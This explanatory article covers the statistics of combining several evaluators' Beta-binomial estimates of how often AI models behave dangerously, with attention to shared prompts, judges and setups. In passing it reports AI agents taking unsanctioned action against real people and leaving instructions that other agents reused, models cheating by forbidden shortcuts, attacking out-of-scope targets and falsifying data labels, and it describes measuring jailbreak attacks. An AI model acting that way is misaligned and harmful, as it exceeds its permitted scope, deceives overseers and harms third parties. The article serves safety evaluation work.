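# Combining several evaluators' Bayesian estimates of how often an AI model behaves dangerously, when their tests overlap

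## Rates, posteriors and the reasons to combine them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model produces a dangerous result and, in many cases, how often. The result might be a completed break-in on a practice computer network, or an answer that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Developers test their own models, and tests are also run by government institutes, non-profit research groups and security companies, some of which pay people to attack models and find their weak points (known as red teaming). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

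Several evaluators may report on the same model soon after its release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and by 2 December at least three outside bodies had published results on it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get around the model's safeguards) would extract help with chemical weapons at 1.4%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The biosecurity group SecureBio covered biological misuse in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). These results concern different dangers, so no formula could merge them into one number. But when several evaluators test for the same danger, whoever decides on the model's release would like a single estimate that uses all their findings.

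Combining estimates is most appealing when the dangerous result is rare. Suppose a model produces it once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who makes 300 attempts will see no dangerous results about 74% of the time. Five evaluators who make 1,500 separate attempts in total will all see none only about 22% of the time. There is also an institutional case for having several testers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued that outside evaluations let others verify a company's safety claims and, together with the developer's own tests, give a fuller picture than the developer may find alone.

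### Attempts, hits and rates

An attempt is one run of the model on one prompt or task. A judge, either a person or another AI model, grades it as a hit if the dangerous result occurred and as a miss if it did not. The rate is the probability that one attempt of a stated kind is a hit. An evaluator observes h hits in n attempts, not the rate itself.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example. Its Zero Energy range simulates a company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result does not establish a success rate of 100%, because a model that succeeded nine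 times in ten would still complete all 12 tests about 28% of the time.

A larger AISI study shows that the measured rate depends on the definition of a hit and on the judge. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted a run as a hit if the model tried to reach its goal by a shortcut that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task. The judge was an AI monitor that read the full record of each run. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), and the rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

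Judges also raise false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The AI judge flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers read a subset of those runs and found no sabotage in any of them.

A rate therefore depends on the whole test setup, not only on the model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this setup as a triplet of attacker, victim model and judge, and warn that their fitted numbers describe one set of harmful queries under one such triplet.

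### From counts to a posterior

Write θ for the unknown rate. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ held before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each possible θ. If the attempts are independent of one another at a given θ, a particular run of h hits and n − h misses has likelihood

θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h).

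The posterior is the evaluator's distribution after seeing the data. It is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one.

For hits and misses the usual choice of prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Its convenience is that it has the same algebraic form as the likelihood, so that multiplying the two only adds exponents:

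Beta(a, b) prior, with h hits in n attempts, gives a Beta(a + h, b + n − h) posterior.

Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model, and Feng and colleagues apply it to jailbreak attempts. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that the two parameters, *a* and *b*, act as pseudo-counts, as if the evaluator had already seen *a* hits and *b* misses. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over every rate from 0 to 1.

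The formula applies directly to AISI's counts. For Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% of 475 runs is 37 hits, so a flat prior gives Beta(38, 439), with a mean of 8.0% and 95% of the probability between roughly 6% and 11%. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes, with no failures, give Beta(13, 1). This puts 95% of the probability on rates above 79%, so the rate is probably high but could still be well below 100%.

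When an evaluator sees few or no hits, the prior can affect the estimate more than one would like. Suppose an evaluator sees no hits in 300 attempts. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), with a mean of 0.33%. A Beta(10, 10) prior has the same mean as the flat prior but is much more concentrated around it. With that prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 310), with a mean of 3.1%. The estimate is roughly ten times higher because the second prior has the same effect as adding ten hits to the data.

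Evaluators should report whole distributions, even though percentages are easier to report, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with two people tossing a coin. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice 3 heads in 10, so both put the chance of heads at 0.3. Averaging their estimates gives 0.3 again, but doesn't show whether the group's estimate is based on 10 tosses, 100 or 110, so the group can't tell how far to revise it after the next tosses. Gray Swan's 1.4% has the same problem if it is reported without its counts. It could stand for 7 hits in 500 attempts or 70 in 5,000, and the posterior for the smaller test would be more than three times as wide.

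In the coin example, if Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, the group has seen 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Beatrice's ten tosses were all among Ahmed's hundred, the group has seen 30 heads in 100, and adding the counts would include ten tosses twice. Babic and colleagues' instruction for such cases is "do not leave anything out, do not overcount". This is easy to follow when both people can compare their individual tosses, but their posteriors alone don't show which tosses they both saw.

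### Two kinds of independence

The property that allows evidence to add up is conditional independence. Two evaluators' results are conditionally independent if someone who already knew the true rate would learn nothing more about one result from seeing the other. In symbols, with h₁ and h₂ for the two hit counts,

P(h₁, h₂ | θ) = P(h₁ | θ) × P(h₂ | θ).

The condition "who already knew the true rate" matters because two good evaluators' results will look related to anyone who doesn't know the rate. Many hits at one evaluator suggest a high rate, which suggests many hits at the other. This relation is harmless because it comes entirely from θ. Any connection that would remain if θ were known causes problems.

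Such connections can arise even inside one evaluator's test. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes one of the ten to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, and the other nine to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43. With a flat prior, the Beta-binomial formula turns nine incidents in 43 runs into a posterior of Beta(10, 35). But one agent had left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them, so misbehaviour in one run could lead to misbehaviour in the next. Nine connected incidents carry less information about the rate than nine separate ones, so Beta(10, 35) is too narrow.

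In debates about AI oversight, "independent" usually means free from the developer's influence, rather than statistically independent. AISI, for example, refers to the legitimacy that comes from having no conflicts of interest. This institutional independence comes in degrees. When the non-profit METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, it took no payment from OpenAI. But it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, and its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises within a range of dates that OpenAI had set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses all of this. These facts matter to a reader deciding how far to trust METR's account, but they do not settle whether its findings are statistically independent of other evaluators' findings.

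Evaluators can have either property without the other. Picture two government institutes that owe the developer nothing, and suppose both grade the same 300 outputs. Institutionally they are beyond reproach, yet once the first has reported, the second has almost nothing to add about the rate. Now picture two teams on the developer's payroll, each with its own prompts, its own fresh outputs and its own graders. If both do honest work, their counts can be conditionally independent even though neither team is free of the developer. (Pressure from management could undo this. If it pushed both teams' counts down by some unknown amount, it would tie their results together as surely as a common set of outputs.)

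The sabotage study is a real but mild example of the mismatch. AISI is part of the British government, but Souly and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the users and the surroundings in tests of Anthropic's own models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself. Another evaluator that made the same choice could have the same blind spots, regardless of who funded it.

### Five evaluators and no hits

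In an invented example, five evaluators test one model for the same dangerous result. Each starts from the flat prior, makes 300 attempts and finds no hits. We assume for now that all five are estimating the same rate and that their judges make no mistakes.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution, however, that a model might sabotage research only where it was confident of escaping notice. A series of tests that finds no sabotage therefore limits the plausible rate for the kind of test the evaluator ran, but is much weaker evidence about other kinds.

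Each evaluator's posterior is Beta(1, 301), so the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^301. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for x gives 1 − 0.05^(1/301), or about 0.99%. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning each evaluator can report a 95% probability that the rate is below it.

Suppose first that the five worked on 1,500 separate outputs, and that their results are conditionally independent. Each posterior is proportional to (1 − θ)^300. Multiplying the five together gives (1 − θ)^1500, which after rescaling is Beta(1, 1501), exactly what one evaluator with 1,500 misses would hold. The upper bound drops to about 0.20%. (Multiplication is this simple only because the prior is flat; how to pool posteriors in general is a matter of its own.)

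Suppose instead that all five evaluators graded the same 300 outputs. If their judges are accurate, the other four reports must match the first. Their agreement is reassuring about the grading but adds no evidence about the model's behaviour. The evidence is still 300 outputs with no dangerous behaviour, so the posterior should stay at Beta(1, 301) and the upper bound at 0.99%. Multiplying the five posteriors would count every output five times.

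| What the five evaluators graded | Correct combined posterior | Mean rate | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 separate outputs | Beta(1, 1501) | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The same 300 outputs | Beta(1, 301) | 0.33% | 0.99% | 22% |

The last column shows how the difference affects a decision. Suppose a developer or regulator has set a limit of 0.5% on the rate and will accept at most a 5% chance that the model is over it. With 1,500 separate outputs, that chance is 0.995^1501, or about 0.05%, and the model passes. With 300 shared outputs, it is 0.995^301, or about 22%, and the model fails. The second chance is about 400 times the first, even though the decision-maker receives the same five reports in both cases.

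Half a percent matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly, which is the situation Feng and colleagues study. At a rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts produce at least one hit about 63% of the time.

Most real overlap will fall somewhere between these extremes, since evaluators may use the same prompts but generate fresh outputs, or share only a judge. The multiplication gives Beta(1, 1501) whether there were 1,500 outputs or 300. It also gives the same result whatever order the five reports are combined in, a property known as order-invariance. Suppose several evaluators each report a posterior for the same rate, and someone updates on those posteriors using an order-invariant rule. If the evaluators share prompts, outputs, software, judges or staff, is the final distribution still the one that their evidence, counted once, supports?

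## Checking that the evaluators estimated the same rate

The invented example assumed that all five evaluators were estimating the same θ, but in real reports they may not be. Two evaluators can each publish an honest, correctly calculated posterior for "the jailbreak rate" of one model and still have measured different quantities. Pooling formulas cannot correct for this, even if they account for overlap carefully.

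Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine comparisons of attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks (or, more often, of harmful requests) that succeed. They say that comparing mismatched rates is like running a medical trial that measures survival at two years for a new treatment and at three years for the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer. Before comparing two rates, they ask whether the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and whether each reported figure is a valid measurement of its own probability. Their concern was ranking models and attacks. Pooling requires more than ranking does, because the average of two different quantities may describe neither.

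### What has to match

Six features of a test determine which rate it estimates.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model version | One evaluator tests a pre-release version, another the released model |
| Safeguards | One tests with the developer's safeguards switched off |
| Population of prompts | One writes requests about fraud, another about hacking |
| Attempts per prompt | One counts single attempts, another counts a prompt as a hit if any of 100 attempts succeeds |
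| Tools | One lets the model run its own code |
| Definition of a hit | One counts every answer that is not a refusal, another only answers that would help a criminal |

Evaluators need more than a name to identify even the model version. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, asks evaluators to record which company served the model, since different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It also asks them to record the safeguards, the prompt templates, the scoring method and how they combined several attempts into one score. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI expects this kind of agreement to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to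 behave. Most rates of dangerous behaviour come from such tests, but much of the checklist still applies to them.

Many published reports would fail the checklist. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most omitted the level and type of access the evaluator had to the model, which can determine whether the evaluator could switch off safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute makes an exception for sensitive material such as chemical and biological test sets, which could help attackers or end up in training data. So for some of the worst dangers, only someone with access to both test sets can check whether two evaluators used the same kind of prompt.

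### Attempts and configurations

If each attempt on a prompt has probability p of a hit, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A model that behaves dangerously in 1% of independent attempts has a 9.6% chance of doing so at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second was allowed one. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

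The rate θ in the Beta-binomial model is the chance per attempt, so evaluators have to convert an at-least-once rate before pooling it with θ. Running the formula backwards is enough if all prompts are equally easy, but they seldom are. Suppose two models both produce a hit on 1% of single attempts. For the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, while for the second, one prompt in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. With 100 attempts per prompt, the at-least-once rate is 63% for the first model and still 1% for the second. Running the formula backwards on the second model's 1% gives about 0.01% per attempt, which is a hundred times too low.

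Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment on two Llama 2 models. They gave the models 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the at-least-once rate rose as sampling became more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of a hit on many requests and raised it slightly on others where it had been almost zero, so the average barely changed. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the single-attempt rate but disagree about how often a persistent attacker would succeed, without either making a mistake. If evaluators published the number of hits and attempts for each prompt, rather than one total, readers could estimate both rates.

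Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on 50 requests to one small model. One method led by 64% to 32% under the original protocols, but trailed by 16% to 66% when both were limited to five responses per request. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the method that fell behind could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the figures vary between runs.

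Attackers can vary their method as well as repeat it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two families of attack in many configurations against small open models, using 100 harmful requests. The share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded (the union) was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best single configuration. In the most extreme case, the average configuration succeeded on 16% of requests, the best on 81%, and the union of all 36 on 100%. An evaluator could have reported any of these as the attack success rate. Part of the gap may come from repetition, since the union gave each request 36 attempts and the best configuration gave it one.

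This matters for pooling when each evaluator used a different configuration. The average of their rates is the success rate of an attacker who picks one configuration at random, and it can't exceed the highest rate any evaluator found. An attacker who tries every configuration may succeed far more often than that highest rate. Estimating this second attacker's success rate requires results for each prompt, which the evaluators' posteriors don't contain.

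### What the joint exercises found

The international network has run three joint testing exercises, which are the closest the field has come to an experiment on the evaluators themselves. In the pilot, reported under the network's earlier name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, although the Singaporean and American teams had shown the model the same worked examples. The three institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to output handling and length limits. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%.

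On a reading-comprehension test the gap had a different cause. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The US score was 82.7 ± 0.3, the UK's 73.3 ± 0.4 and Singapore's 77.5. (These are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy, rather than simple success rates.) If someone treated the US and UK scores as independent estimates of one quantity, read the margins as standard errors and weighted each score by its precision, they would get 79.3 ± 0.2. This combined score has a smaller margin than either original, lies far outside both teams' margins and doesn't estimate the model's performance on either team's version of the test.

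After the pilot, which measured ability, the next exercise measured responses to harmful requests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates it to February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering five kinds of harm. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points of it. Some kinds of harm did not follow this pattern. On attempts to get round the safeguards, at least one model dropped to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English was 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Because the gap between languages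 varies with the kind of harm, no single adjustment would convert an English rate into a Japanese one.

A third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents. In one of the exercise's two strands, two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. The better model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. These are single runs, so some of the spread is chance. If the better model's true pass rate had been 46% (its average) in every language, and the results were independent, the gap between its highest and lowest rates would typically have been about 12 points. The actual gap was 24 points. Some of the excess may be due to differences in translation quality, or to different institutes annotating different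 languages.

In the other strand, British, European Union and Australian teams ran two open models on hacking puzzles, ten times per puzzle, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. One model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the InterCode set and 11% on Cybench, and an evaluator could fairly report either figure as its success rate at hacking puzzles. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, cut that model's average InterCode score by about 39% across the range tested but hardly affected the other model. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

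Neither changing the prompts nor removing individual tools had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. The tool result is weak evidence, though, because the models easily worked around the missing tools, for example by running Python from the command line. UK AISI recommends a quick trial of the settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test. Evaluators pooling their results would also have to agree on how to use the trial's findings, since tuning separately could leave them with different setups.

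### What counts as a hit

The widest disagreement in any of these studies came from the definition of a hit. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight kinds of attack on three models in several ways. One method counted a response as a hit if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Another used an AI judge to rate how specific and convincing the answer was. For one kind of attack, the phrase list produced 144 hits in 150 cases (96.0%) and the AI judge produced 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 merely restated the request. Restating a request isn't refusing it, so these responses were correctly counted as hits under the phrase list's definition. With a flat prior, the two counts give posteriors of Beta(145, 7) and Beta(5, 147), which are narrow and far apart.

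Some safety tests count failures that involve no dangerous behavior. In the fraud and leaks tests, Seah and colleagues counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task and, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. The better model had an average pass rate of 46%, but it did not necessarily do something dangerous in the other 54% of tasks. An evaluator who counted only harmful actions could get a lower rate from the same transcripts.

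Definitions can also depend on where the evaluator is. Canadian annotators in the multilingual exercise came across a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that was meant to test for copyright violations, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity, from a published test set, against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

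Evaluators who have kept the model's outputs can often solve this problem by agreeing on one definition and grading everything again. (A judge may still make mistakes in applying it.)

### One rate, related rates or separate reports

Whoever combines the reports now has to decide whether the evaluators estimated one common rate, several related rates, or quantities that should not be pooled.

It is reasonable to assume a common rate when all six features match. The evaluators can use different prompts if they draw them from the same population in the same way. Comparing their counts gives a partial check of the assumption. Suppose two evaluators each make 300 separate attempts and find 3 and 12 hits. If they share a rate, each of the 15 hits was equally likely to come from either evaluator, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to look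 for a difference in the setups.

Agreement between the counts is weaker evidence of a common rate when hits are rare. If two evaluators' true rates differ tenfold, at 0.02% and 0.2%, and each makes 300 attempts, there is a 52% chance that neither sees a hit. Five reports of zero hits, as in the invented example, therefore can't establish a common rate, and any argument for one has to be based on how the evaluators ran their tests. The evaluators can check more directly by each running a sample of the other's prompts in their own setup. Different results on the same prompts, beyond what chance would explain, suggest that the setup or the judge caused the difference.

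Evaluators' rates can be treated as related when the evaluators agree on the model, the safeguards, the attempt budget and the definition of a hit, but wrote their own prompts or worked in different languages. Each evaluator i then has its own rate θᵢ, drawn from a common distribution with some mean and spread. The evidence for this treatment is that the estimates differ by more than chance would produce, and nobody could have predicted whose would be higher. The language results from the joint exercises look roughly like this. For the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues used a hierarchical Beta-binomial model, which is of this general kind and let results from some tasks and models inform the estimates for others. It grouped results by task and model rather than by evaluator.

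The choice between assuming a common rate and assuming related rates has a large effect on how certain the answer looks. Suppose the evaluators' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around an average of 1%. With five evaluators, the standard error of that average can't fall below 0.5/√5, or about 0.22 points, even if each makes a million attempts. Lowering it further would require more evaluators with their own setups. Under the common-rate assumption, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. Wrongly assuming a common rate therefore makes the posterior too narrow, even if the evaluators shared nothing. The drawback of assuming related rates is that five evaluators provide little information about the spread, so the result will depend a good deal on its prior.

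Some reports should stay separate, most clearly those whose setups differ in a way known to raise or lower the rate, such as having safeguards on or off, or allowing one attempt rather than 100. For instance, AISI's twelve successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took place without the model's cyber safeguards. Averaging them with results from the protected model would give a figure that depended mostly on how many evaluators happened to test each version. With good records, evaluators can sometimes make such reports comparable by recounting hits per attempt or grading the outputs again. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repairs after the fact are often infeasible without very detailed logs, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs and of the judge's assessments.

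How to treat the scores also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. In the pilot's reading test, a decision-maker who wants to know how the model performs under the varied instructions ordinary users write could treat the three institutes' scores as related. One who wants to know what the model can do with skilled prompting should start from the American team's 82.7 and not lower it because of the other two scores.

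## Recording what the evaluators share

Whoever combines several reports on the same rate, or on related rates, has to find out how much of their evidence is shared. It is best to record this before choosing a formula, because someone who has already seen the pooled estimate may look harder for overlap when the estimate is unwelcome.

### Four kinds of overlap

Evaluators can share outputs, prompts, tools or people. "Tools" covers the judge, the software that runs the test, and the elicitation methods (techniques for drawing out the dangerous behaviour). "People" includes their training and any briefing from the developer. Each kind of overlap damages a different part of the pooled estimate.

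Sharing graded outputs inflates the amount of evidence, as when the five evaluators in the invented example all graded the same 300 outputs.

Evaluators who use the same prompts but generate fresh outputs collect new evidence only about those prompts. In the earlier example, one prompt in a hundred always triggers the dangerous behavior and the rest never do. If five evaluators all use the same 100 randomly chosen prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them ever sees the behavior, however often they repeat the test. If each uses a separate set of 100 prompts, the chance is 0.7%. With shared prompts, the pooled estimate therefore understates the uncertainty about prompts that nobody tried.

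Shared tools can bias the estimate. A judge that misses half the hits will roughly halve the rate that every evaluator using it reports, and more attempts only narrow the posterior around the wrong value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a fault in SEC-bench Pro, a public test built on 183 software vulnerabilities. The public grader could not accurately trace a crash to the code responsible, which limited the accuracy of the scores. OpenAI changed its own grading and told the maintainer, but anyone still using the public grader would have the same problem. Shared settings can also bias the estimate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which AISI raised the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59%. Evaluators who had all stopped at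 10 million could have agreed closely on a figure that was too low for a well-funded attacker.

Evaluators who trained together tend to run the same tests. If two red teams learned from the same catalogue of attacks, both may miss attacks outside it, and their two reports of no successful attacks will look like stronger evidence of safety than they are.

A briefing can have the same effect, and it can also lead several evaluators to include the same data in their priors. Suppose a developer tells five evaluators that it saw no hits in 1,000 attempts, and each evaluator adds this to a flat prior, giving Beta(1, 1001). Each then makes 300 separate attempts without a hit and reports Beta(1, 1301). Multiplying the five reports gives Beta(1, 6501), as if there had been 6,500 attempts. There were actually 2,500, but the multiplication counts the developer's 1,000 five times.

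### Making the record

Each evaluator can start by listing:

1. every prompt and output behind its count, with an identifier and a note of who produced it
2. the software, judge and elicitation methods, with their versions and settings
3. the people who wrote attacks or graded outputs, where they trained and which other evaluators they have worked for
4. whatever the developer supplied, including guidance, prompts and earlier results, and when it arrived

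Someone then compares the lists pair by pair (five evaluators make ten pairs) and records how much of each kind of item the two evaluators share. If the lists don't show this, the entry should be "unknown", because readers may take a blank to mean there is no overlap.

The full lists of prompts are worth keeping, because counts of how many prompts each pair of evaluators shares can be ambiguous. Suppose three evaluators use 300 prompts each, and every pair has 100 in common. Together they used 700 different prompts if all three share the same 100, but only 600 if each pair shares a separate 100.

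Evaluators who can't share their prompts, such as those in some chemical and biological test sets, could compare hashes of them instead. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and identical texts give identical codes. Comparing hashes would miss a prompt that one evaluator had reworded or translated.

### Who tested the recent models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing of eight developers' 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the most named testers, with nine. At least five of them looked at biological misuse or at jailbreaks that would enable it, so someone might want to pool their results. The comparison lists no outside testers for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

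The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long evaluators had access, based on developers' and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the exact figures need some caution. The table combines these two compilations with OpenAI's system card and METR's own account of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. CAISI is the US government's testing centre.

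| Model | Outside evaluators and length of access | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nine named bodies; METR had three weeks | Some access to versions without filters or refusal training |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research, under a week each | AISI had an early version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed bodies; the longest access was three to five weeks | Safety filters off |
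| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI, eight days; CAISI, one week | CAISI spent at least two or three days on red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI, three working days; CAISI, one week | Apollo also had access but gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, eight days; also AISI and Apollo | SecureBio had two pre-release versions |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo, three days; also AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed red teams | Apollo could read the model's reasoning on two of the days |
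| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR, ten business days | Visible reasoning, plus Anthropic's own results |

miclchen notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Most of the periods in the table are much shorter. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. An evaluator that accepts a three-day period will probably use existing test sets, software and attacks, and other evaluators may be using the same ones.

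OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports each outside evaluator's results separately. Apollo saw the model falsify data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. AISI saw it attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. SecureBio found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused. The three evaluators measured different behaviors, so pooling their rates would make little sense.

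The four private red teams' results come closer to being suitable for pooling, since all four teams looked for jailbreaks and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. But their reports can't count as four independent results of zero, because all four teams used a testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked an attack, and OpenAI applied the same severity criteria to all the findings. OpenAI also describes long-standing relationships in which testers come to know its policies, evaluation criteria and safeguards. This probably makes them better attackers, but it also makes them more likely to have overlooked the same things.

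The group of evaluators changes from one model to the next, so a record of overlap for one model is only a starting point for its successor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Later that September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for US agencies' own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI had also paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*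 (2026) that most testing could resume.

### What these evaluators had in common

Developers supply much of what their evaluators share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that GPT-5's testers received early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and some of OpenAI's own results. Outside testers also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and says that payment never depends on the result. If a developer used such a review to hold back unfavourable reports, it would bias any estimate pooled from the published ones, even if the evaluators shared nothing else.

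METR's work on Anthropic's Mythos models shows how much one evaluator's reliance on the developer can vary. For its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its own hardest software tasks and received little extra information from Anthropic. For its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview. In its November 2026 report on Mythos 5.2, the main evidence of improvement was one of METR's own tasks together with information from Anthropic.

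Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 described METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR's agreement is worth something because its staff examined the evidence and added their own tests. But both assessments used Anthropic's benchmark scores, so pooling the assessments as independent would count those scores twice.

The outside evaluators of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but the same internal experts at the company reviewed the outputs, rated how severe the harm was and wrote the reports. If those experts were too lenient, the error would have affected every group's results. The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not name the groups, so a reader can't check what else they shared.

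Several evaluators also use the same test sets. SecureBio gave GPT-6 Astra its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which the model scored 57.8%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists a version of the same test in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also lists parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, in the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Nobody would pool these scores, because they come from different models. But if a developer and an outside evaluator both gave VCT to one model, their tests would share prompts even if they never communicated.

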